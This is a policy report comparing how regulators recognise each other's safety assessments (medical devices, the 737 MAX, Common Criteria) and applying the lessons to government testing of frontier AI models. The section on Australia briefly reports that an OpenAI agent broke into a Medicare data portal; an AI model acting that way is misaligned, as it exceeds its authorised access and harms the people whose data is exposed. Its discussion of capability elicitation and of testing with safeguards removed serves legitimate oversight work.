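The European Union relies on certifiers called notified bodies, most of them private, rather than a government agency to check medium- and high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. The manufacturer pays a notified body to examine its procedures and often the device's design. National governments appoint and supervise these bodies, and in 2012 a certificate from one of them was in principle valid in 32 countries, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Revision of the Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* (2012).

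TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, certified Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP had declared that it used medical silicone, but for years it filled many of its implants with industrial silicone. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) estimates that up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP's silicone implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory repeatedly but always announced its visits, and nobody tested the implants in a laboratory. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the certifier.

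The French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, after doctors reported an unusual number of ruptures. It could have done so sooner if more doctors had reported them. The EU's scientific advisers concluded in 2014 that there was no convincing medical reason to remove intact PIP implants, but by then many women had already had a second operation.

TÜV Rheinland may have done most of what the law required. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they had evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Even a conscientious certifier could have missed the fraud if it relied on announced visits and paperwork, which are much better at catching careless manufacturers than dishonest ones.

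### Did manufacturers shop for lenient certifiers?

In 2011, manufacturers could choose from 78 certifiers, so they could look for a lenient one. National authorities and manufacturers told the European Commission that the certifiers differed considerably in how thoroughly they examined devices, and the certifiers agreed.

In one case, manufacturers of a new type of catheter complained that a certifier had not properly examined a competitor's product. After a long investigation, the country responsible for the certifier stopped it from assessing such catheters because the certifier lacked the expertise. The competitor may have picked that certifier for its leniency or may not have known about the problem, but either way it had an advantage over companies whose certifiers did the job properly.

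In 2012, undercover reporters for *The Daily Telegraph* tested the system more directly by asking certifiers to approve a dangerous hip replacement the reporters had made up. They reported that some certifiers in eastern and south-eastern Europe, including Hungary, were willing to do so. The Hungarian government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* replied that no Hungarian certifier had issued a certificate, signed a contract or made an offer. The government had an interest in clearing Hungary's certifiers, but its denial was specific, and it did not cover the other countries.

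In 2018, a large international investigation by journalists concluded that manufacturers could game the system too easily, according to PMLive's *Medical devices probe uncovers need for “drastic regulatory changes”*. These investigations make it likely that a determined company could find a lenient certifier, but they don't show how many companies did.

Records of refused applications would help, but they need careful reading. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) gives the reasons for 1,149 refusals. In 55% of them, the government had not authorised the certifier to assess that kind of device. In another 16%, the application was incomplete. A company that changes certifier after a refusal is therefore often looking, legitimately, for one that is allowed to do the work.

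### Inspecting the certifiers

After the PIP fraud, European governments agreed to let foreign experts inspect their certifiers. From early 2013, teams from several countries and the European Commission joined the national authority on these inspections. By the end of 2014, they had done 25 joint assessments in 23 countries, according to the European Commission's *PIP Action Plan*.

Every certifier they assessed had between five and 20 faults, and about half had at least one major fault. Many could not prove that their staff were qualified, or had not examined manufacturers' clinical evidence closely enough. Of the 22 certifiers assessed in the first year, only five had ever made an unannounced visit to a manufacturer. Another 14 had the right to make such visits under their contracts or terms but had never used it.

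*Notified bodies dropping like flies* (Maxwell, 2013) reported that, by October 2013, the assessment teams had audited 12 certifiers and authorities had sanctioned at least five. Some had to stop work temporarily or recheck every certificate they had issued, and one lost its appointment. The teams also found weaknesses in some of the national authorities that supervised certifiers, and at least one government quickly strengthened its own as a result.

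This is some of the best evidence that checks on assessors can raise standards. Governments had already approved all these certifiers, and manufacturers could use their certificates across Europe. Only outside checks revealed the faults, and certifiers had to correct them to keep their appointment. In late 2013 the EU made joint assessments compulsory for new appointments and renewals. It also told certifiers to make surprise visits and to compare how much raw material a factory had bought with how many products it had made, a check that might well have exposed PIP.

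Many certifiers left the business. The number working under the main law on devices fell from 73 to 63 in a year, according to Clinica's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015). By October 2025, only 51 had qualified under the stricter law that replaced it, though 12 more applications were pending. Some gave up without waiting for an assessment. Swissmedic's *Intensified surveillance of medical devices* attributes departures in Switzerland and elsewhere to the tougher requirements. Some that left were probably incompetent, but others may have been competent and certified too few devices to justify the cost.

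The reform did less for everyday supervision. National authorities still monitor certifiers in different ways between joint assessments, with no direct central oversight. The European Commission's 2025 evaluation found supervision uneven, and more manufacturers disagreed than agreed that certifiers had become more consistent. No major device scandal has occurred since the new law, but the EU lacks good figures on device safety before it, so nobody can say how much safer patients are.

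### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have recognised each other's work for decades. The country where an aircraft is designed certifies it, and other countries then "validate" that certificate, usually by examining only what is new or unusual. This saves a lot of work, and few countries employ enough engineers to assess a whole airliner themselves.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it the same month. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as first planned, but did not fully update the safety documents it gave the FAA.

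In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Countries that had accepted the FAA's certificate were relying on Boeing more than they may have realised. American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, and the FAA had delegated much of the work on MCAS. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete system. The FAA therefore knew too little to judge independently whether Boeing's assessment was adequate. EASA had left MCAS to the FAA because nothing in the documents marked it as critical.

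Brazil's regulator did its own evaluation of what pilots would need to learn, and included MCAS. The FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of its training requirements after a Boeing pilot misled it about how the system worked. Brazil did not find the design flaw, but even this narrow check identified a training need that it would have missed by relying on the FAA's certificate.

The certificate also did not keep other countries informed once the aircraft was in service. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The estimate became public a year later.

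### Europe checks for itself

Trust in the FAA collapsed within days of the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, EASA and many others followed on 12 March, and the FAA, which would normally have led, acted on 13 March. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France instead of the United States.

EASA then told the FAA that it would not delegate approval of Boeing's changes. It also reviewed flight controls well beyond MCAS, because they had gone through the same approval process, and ran its own flight tests. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

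The American and European authorities required much the same repair. MCAS now compares two sensors, and pilots can overpower it. EASA went further by temporarily banning certain precision approaches, letting pilots silence a distracting false alarm, and getting Boeing to agree to develop a third source of data on the angle of the wing. Even if EASA's review had only confirmed the FAA's conclusion, it would have been worth having, because Europeans had little reason at that point to accept the FAA's word alone.

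Countries had trusted the FAA mostly because of its reputation, earned over decades in which flying became extremely safe. That record was evidence of how the FAA had worked in the past, but it did not show how much of the work on a particular aircraft the FAA had handed to the manufacturer. A partner would have needed to ask who had examined each important system and what they had seen.

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS that act without a pilot's command, and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who work on its behalf. EASA said it would look more closely at American designs. Recognition continued, but with more checking by the authority that accepts the certificate.

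### Security certificates for software

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and the chips in bank cards. They are the closest precedent for AI evaluations because the products are complex software or depend on it, and testers keep some of what they know secret.

A company that wants a certificate hires a private laboratory licensed by a national scheme. The laboratory tests the product, and the scheme's certification body, usually part of a government security agency, reviews the work and issues the certificate. More than 30 countries accept these certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Those that also issue certificates must let experts from other members assess their scheme about every five years. The experts follow an evaluation as it happens.

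Other members accept certificates but don't issue them. Common Criteria's *News and Events* announced in August 2025 that Cyprus had joined on these terms. Existing members lose little when a small country joins this way, since they don't have to trust its laboratories. Britain's case is more worrying because it helped found the arrangement but stopped issuing certificates in 2019, and now relies on other countries' schemes. If many capable members did the same, few would be left to do the testing.

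The standard has seven levels. At level 2, a laboratory checks how the product should behave, repeats some of the developer's tests and looks for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills could exploit. At level 4, it also examines source code and tries more difficult attacks. The highest levels require mathematical descriptions of the design and resistance to very capable attackers. Under the arrangement of May 2000, members recognised certificates up to level 4.

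Even when these certificates were accurate, they could give a buyer very little information. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, although it needed frequent security patches. The evaluation had assumed that users were not hostile and that competent staff managed the system, which was unrealistic for a computer connected to the internet. Developers could largely choose which security claims a laboratory tested, so two level 4 firewalls might have passed quite different tests. Members also worried that some laboratories were more thorough than others.

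In September 2014, the members therefore replaced the arrangement. They now have to recognise most certificates only up to level 2, so a country can treat a level 4 certificate as level 2, as *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, explains. The exception is a certificate based on a specification that members wrote together for one type of product. These specifications state which functions a laboratory must test and how, and can include some deeper tests. Experts keep revising them, and in late 2025 they invited public comments on changes to the tests for drive encryption.

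### Why deeper tests are harder to recognise

If a test consists of fixed steps, two competent laboratories should get the same result, and a foreign expert can check that result by repeating the test. A search for unknown weaknesses depends much more on the searchers' skill. If they find nothing, the product may be secure, or they may have missed something.

Suppose one product in five has a serious hidden flaw. If a strong laboratory finds 90% of these flaws, about 2% of the products it passes will still have one. If a weak laboratory finds only 30%, the figure is 15%. Both laboratories issue the same certificate, so a foreign government that sees only the certificate can't tell whether the laboratory was strong or weak.

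The government could learn more from the full test report, but people are reluctant to share reports of deep tests. These reports may describe source code that the developer showed to one laboratory in confidence, or attacks that would still work on other products. Some certification bodies also belong to intelligence agencies. The American scheme, for example, is part of the National Security Agency, which has reasons to withhold from 30 governments some of what it knows about breaking into software.

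A smaller group of European countries partly solved this problem by recognising each other's certificates up to level 7, but only for a few types of product, mainly smart cards, and only from schemes that had shown they could do such work. Laboratories, chip makers and government agencies met regularly to update a confidential catalogue of attacks, so that every laboratory tested products against the same attacks. The EU has since replaced this arrangement with a common certification scheme, which began operating in February 2025.

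Even this group missed a serious flaw. In 2017, researchers led by a Czech university found that chips made by the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys. An attacker with a card's public key could work out its private key at a cost a criminal gang could afford. Some of the chips had certificates at level 5 or above, and the flaw dated from 2012 or earlier. Estonia had used the chips in about 750,000 identity cards and had to suspend the cards' digital certificates until their holders updated them. The researchers found the flaw by studying patterns in the keys, without access to Infineon's confidential design. Keeping the design secret did not protect the chips and probably delayed the discovery.

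Tests of a frontier model's dangerous abilities resemble the deeper levels. The result depends on the evaluators' skill at drawing out what the model can do, and they keep many test questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. A full account of how they got a model to help with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. Many countries could fairly easily recognise each other's results from simple, published tests, but recognition of the tests they most need to trust would probably have to be limited to a smaller group.

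### What the repairs cost

All three systems have used foreign experts to examine the assessor's own work. For European devices, appointing a certifier this way is slow, taking 1,041 days on average under the new law, although the most recent appointment took 745. The two longest steps come after the international teams visit, when the certifier corrects its faults and the national authority checks the corrections and decides, so the teams are not the main cause of the delay.

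Stricter certification has also left some patients without access to devices. A new certificate covering a product and the manufacturer's quality system usually takes 13 to 24 months, and manufacturers are responsible for about half of that time. The EU has had to extend the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. Some manufacturers have stopped selling devices for rare conditions because sales would not cover the cost of certification.

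Each system also limited which assessments others had to accept without checking. European governments now specify which types of device each certifier may assess, EASA took back decisions it had left to the FAA, and the Common Criteria members lowered the maximum level of certificate they had to recognise. These limits bring back some of the duplication that recognition was meant to remove. A software company with a level 4 certificate may need a second evaluation to satisfy a foreign buyer, and an aircraft manufacturer has to answer questions from two sets of engineers.

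A country can check a partner's safety evaluation only if it still employs people who are able to. EASA could review the 737 MAX because it employs engineers who certify Airbus aircraft. Many other countries could order the MAX grounded but had nobody who could judge whether Boeing had fixed it, so they had to wait for the FAA or EASA to decide. Employing such experts costs money every year, even in years when the partner makes no serious mistakes.

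## Who tests frontier AI models, and whose results count

Unlike a drug inspector's decision to pass or fail a factory, most government tests of frontier models have no legal consequences that another country could recognise. American, British and Canadian institutes test models with developers' consent and mostly produce advice. The European Union requires evaluations but leaves most of them to the developers.

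The table is current as of late 2026. None of the governments listed appears to have a formal procedure for accepting another country's evaluation of a frontier model.

| Jurisdiction | Who tests | Is testing compulsory? | What comes out | Is a foreign result accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | CAISI, and security agencies for hacking ability | Not in law | Advice and classified assessments | No procedure |
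| California, New York | Developers | They must assess risks, but outside testing is optional | Published safety plans | No procedure |
| Illinois | Developers and independent assessors | Yes | Independent assessments | No procedure |
| UK | AI Security Institute | No | Advice and published reports | Informally at most |
| EU | Developers, with the AI Office able to step in | Yes, for the most capable models | Evidence that can lead to a legal finding | Not for these models |
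| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | No | Research and advice | No, though it is working on standards with Britain |
| Australia | Its AI safety institute | No, but the government plans new rules | Advice | Undecided |

### Voluntary testing in the United States

CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

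In June 2026, President Trump added a second channel by executive order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

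This complicates recognition because the NSA makes the decision. Foreign AI institutes would naturally deal with CAISI, a civilian body whose parent agency has only a consulting role under the order.

The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and it was unclear whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

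The review reportedly covers only closed models, which developers keep under their own control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) notes that Meta and Nvidia are developing open models, which anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted the rules to cover both kinds, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. The best open models are Chinese, so a country that relied on the American review would learn nothing about some of the models its companies are most likely to download and modify.

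The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that the president could not have created one without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. But the government has other ways to press developers. Ten days after the order, it used export controls to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, and launched the model widely only after the administration agreed in July.

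The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticizes this administration, but a developer that has just seen a rival lose access to its customers does have a strong reason to agree to the government's requests. Even so, a foreign government could not treat the permission for GPT-5.6 like a drug approval, because nobody has published the standard, the test results or the reasons for the decision.

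Congress could make testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which is mainly about discrimination but would require certain models to be evaluated before use. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set out security testing for frontier models. The Center for American Progress mentions two more recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with dangerous models. None of these appears to have passed.

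### What the states require

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives government bodies a role in checking their claims (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027.

The three states have different rules on outside testing. In July 2025, California's legislators added a requirement that developers hire an independent evaluator, then removed it. New York's legislators did much the same after fierce opposition. Both states now require developers only to say whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement, CSIS reports, and the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that annual independent audits will start there in 2028.

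An Illinois audit is the closest thing in American law to a result another country could recognise. It might be of limited use, because an auditor need not test the model to confirm that a company follows its own safety plan. Illinois also could not sign a mutual recognition agreement by itself, because the US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for other agreements with foreign powers. A foreign government could accept the audits without an agreement. But the audits may never begin, because the Trump administration wants a federal law that would override state AI rules.

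### Europe's duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can extend these duties to smaller models it considers dangerous enough. Developers must evaluate all these models, but may do so themselves. They must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report incidents.

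A voluntary code of practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone qualified. Industry complained that this exceeded the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the group that drafted this part, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for a shortage of evaluators is understandable, but it could release companies from this duty when outside expertise is scarcest.

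The AI Office can test a model itself under Article 92 of the Act, either to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough or to investigate a serious risk. The European Commission can then require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. In the other jurisdictions, a government test of a frontier model does not lead to a legal finding in this way.

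American and European rules also cover different models. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that about 18 models were above the European threshold and three of those were also above the Californian one. On those figures, Europe would have had no Californian assessment to recognise for most of the models under its strictest duties.

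The rules also cover different risks. American state laws concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control over AI. The European code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The AI Office could use a good American test of a model's hacking ability, but it would need to get the rest of the evaluation elsewhere.

### Article 39 and foreign assessors

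The AI Act allows the EU to accept foreign assessors, but only for what it calls high-risk AI systems. These include software that screens job applicants and AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. Before selling such a system, its maker must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Makers can often do this themselves, but otherwise they need a notified body, the same type of certifier that approved the PIP breast implants.

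The European Commission's *Article 39* gives the text in force since July 2026, under which a certifier based outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with its country. The certifier must also either meet the Act's requirements for European notified bodies, on matters such as independence and competent staff, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Because the wording is "may", an agreement makes authorisation possible but does not guarantee it to any particular certifier.

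A foreign certifier authorised in this way would apply European requirements. If the EU concluded such an agreement with South Korea, a Korean laboratory could approve recruitment software for sale in Europe, and Korea would not have to change its own rules on such software. Korean customers might benefit from some of the laboratory's expertise, but the agreement would not ensure this. India's laboratory inspectorate had a similarly narrow effect.

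Recital 127, in the Act's preamble, refers to the EU's commitments under World Trade Organization rules and says the European Commission should actively pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. The EU does not appear to have concluded any agreement under Article 39.

That is not surprising, because much of the system that foreign certifiers would join is not ready. Article 39 has applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national assessment systems. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, other countries have little reason to spend years negotiating.

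Nothing similar exists for general-purpose models. The Act defines conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so Article 39 does not cover the tests that developers and the AI Office carry out on frontier models. Article 92 lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The Commission might be able to hire a foreign evaluator that way, but the evaluator would be running a new test rather than having an existing one recognised. A developer could also send the AI Office a British report as part of its evidence, and the Office could decide how much weight to give it.

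### Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and about ten other countries have since created similar bodies. The institute cannot legally compel companies to hand over their models, so it relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). They write that the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers get free expert testing, which helps explain why they cooperated for so long without a law.

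The institute also has trouble keeping staff, who can earn more elsewhere. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI, told Axios that British officials he was working with had left suddenly for jobs at OpenAI.

On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed an agreement between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two governments will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". It is one of the few official documents on frontier AI to mention recognition, but it refers to recognition of security practices and does not commit either country to accept the other's model evaluations.

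Under the rest of the agreement, the two governments will regularly exchange information about AI capabilities, risks and testing methods, but will only explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Of the ways drug regulators cooperate, they have agreed to share information and are considering dividing up the work. Canada has no general requirement that frontier models be tested. Its government proposed a broader AI law in 2022, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

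Australia announced an AI safety institute in November 2025. The next month, its national AI plan dropped earlier proposals for mandatory safeguards and relied mainly on existing law. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. By November, the government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to the magazine Information Age.

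If Australia makes testing compulsory, it will have to decide whether an American or British test satisfies the requirement. The leading developers are all based abroad, and a new institute might struggle to test every model quickly. Accepting foreign results would save time and money, but Australia would need a way to obtain those results and judge their quality.

### The dispute over British access

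In early September 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to the UK institute. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said it had made the model available only to certain American organisations and was working with the US government to widen access.

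On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report.

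A senior American official told Politico that the US should go first "because they're American companies". The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the models went to partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

This is partly reasonable, because if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the US government will want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. Each additional organisation with access also adds some risk of a leak. But Britain has to protect its hospitals and power stations from the same flaws, so it has just as much reason to want to test the model early. A short head start for American agencies would be easier to defend than an open-ended delay.

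The June order gives the US government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", a term the order does not define. If the White House counts the UK institute as one of those partners, British testers have to wait up to 30 days longer than the US government for a model whenever its developer takes part in the scheme.

The dispute seems to have ended on 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) is a Reuters story based on the same report, published before the White House or the companies had commented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November, treat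 access as restored after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap in access had begun more than two weeks before the Politico report.

The UK institute had done nothing to lose the developers' trust, and there is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI wanted to stop working with it. Voluntary testing depended on the goodwill of the developer's home government as well as the developer's own. Britain regained access because a minister successfully asked for it. A country with less influence in Washington might have waited longer, and Britain has no guarantee of keeping its access if the US government intervenes again.

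Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models before companies sell them in Britain. That would help if a developer were reluctant to allow testing, but less if the American government were, because the company could launch in Britain later. Britain could insist on testing first, as the FDA insisted on inspecting the toripalimab factory, but British businesses would then go without the newest models while their foreign competitors used them.

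After a model's public launch, the institute can use it like any other customer, but this is a poor substitute for early access. Developers sometimes give government testers a version with its safeguards removed, which shows much more clearly what the model could do if somebody got around them. Testing after launch also comes too late to persuade the developer to fix a problem before release.

During those weeks in the autumn, Britain had to rely mainly on what the developers and the US government chose to tell it about the new models. It has the best-funded government AI body in the world, according to Bloomberg, yet it was not much better off than a country without an institute. A formal agreement could prevent this by guaranteeing access or at least a full report. But the US government would have to want such an agreement, and it can already test the American models first without one.

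### When the evidence is secret

Even a friendly government may be unable to share its results. As with the deeper software security tests, a full report could help an attacker, so governments have good reason to classify the details of tests on hacking and biological weapons.

The June order classifies the whole American process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention foreign governments. A partner country might therefore learn only whether the NSA had designated a model as a covered frontier model.

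A conclusion shared without evidence is of limited use because it combines a measurement with a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in three attempts out of ten. A government with a threshold of five would say the model was below it, but another government might set its threshold at two. If the second government receives only the first one's conclusion, it will wrongly think the model is safe by its own standard. Sharing the score as well would prevent this mistake and might reveal little about how the model got in.

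A foreign government could not tell from the score alone how well the evaluators had elicited the model's capabilities. It would need to see their methods, which are often the most sensitive part of the evaluation.

Few people outside the NSA can check its work either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, also assess the models. These centres already have staff and secure buildings, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Foreign governments would still rely on an American conclusion, but a second group of experts would have examined the evidence behind it.

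American and European drug regulators largely solved their problem with confidential inspection reports, but they had mostly been deleting companies' trade secrets from those reports. Governments will be much more reluctant to hand over information that could help someone attack their power grids.

Secrecy can also bias the results that a partner country sees. An institute can easily publish a finding that a model was no help in making a weapon, but it may have to withhold a finding that the model was very helpful. A country that relied on published reports would therefore underestimate the risk. It could not safely treat a missing report as a warning either, because the institute might never have tested the model.

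Close allies can get around some of this. Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive AI reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Officials with security clearance could then examine the evidence. The EU's AI Office and the AI institutes of Japan and France are outside the alliance, and better testing alone would not get them the classified evidence. If recognition of the most important tests depended on such evidence, countries outside the alliance would have less reason to improve their testing in order to join a mutual recognition arrangement.

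## Whether two institutes testing the same model reach the same result

A government that received a foreign institute's full report would still want to know whether its own institute would have reached the same result. Two competent institutes can get quite different scores for the same model, and the scores alone don't show why.

Most of the public evidence comes from a network of AI institutes formed in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, towards the end of 2025. The network has published three joint testing exercises, the last from July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate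 AI Independently?*, found no later one.

### What changes a score

Testers make many choices before a model attempts its first task, and each can change the score. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how British, Australian and EU testers measured some of these effects in July 2025. They gave two open models sets of hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time.

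The choice of puzzles mattered most. One set had 40 professional-level puzzles, and the other had 79 that were much easier for both models. With a limit of 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), one model solved more than half of the easier puzzles but only about 5% of the harder ones. Two institutes could therefore both test that model correctly and reach opposite conclusions about its hacking ability because they used different puzzles.

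Elicitation made less difference than the testers expected. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Removing one of the models' tools had no significant effect either, probably because the remaining tools could do much the same job. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance and barely affected the other's. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes.

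These results may not apply to stronger models. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, warns that a more capable model might make good use of a larger budget, so a low limit would make it look weaker than it is. Faults in the test can have the same effect. The models had run into bugs in the test computer, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the puzzles they failed.

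Results also depend on how many attempts testers allow and how they count them. Each model tried each puzzle ten times. On the easier set, one model had mixed results on 49% of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts but not others, and the other model had mixed results on 57%. Suppose a model solves a puzzle on 30% of its attempts. It scores 30% if testers average the attempts, but has a 97% chance of passing if one success in ten is enough (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The average is more useful to a company that wants a dependable assistant, but a government worried about criminals should care more about the chance of at least one success, because criminals can keep trying.

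Testers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A model that refuses most hacking tasks with safeguards on may score highly on the same tasks with safeguards off. Both results can be correct, but a government that mistook one for the other could badly misjudge the danger.

### Three institutes, one model

The network's pilot exercise in November 2024 is the clearest published case of several institutes running the same tests on the same model. American, British and Singaporean testers gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, two easy public tests. One was a set of school maths problems, and the other was a reading comprehension test that included questions the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The table gives the scores from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety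 Institutes* (2024).

| Institute | Maths problems | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% |

On the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples, but their scores differed by more than six points. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software picked out the final answer in different ways and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one.

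The reading scores differed because the institutes prompted the model differently. The American team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining the instructions. The other two teams gave it basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with help, and the other two are closer to what a casual user would get.

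The reading scores differed by more than nine points even though these tests had known right answers and the experts met every week. Differences could easily be larger on a test of hacking or biology, where testers have more to decide. The institutes could explain the maths gap only because they could see each other's code and transcripts. A government that received only the 89.9% score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

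American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Dividing the work let them test more, but separate tests can't show whether they would have got the same result on the same test.

### Disagreement over what counts as safe

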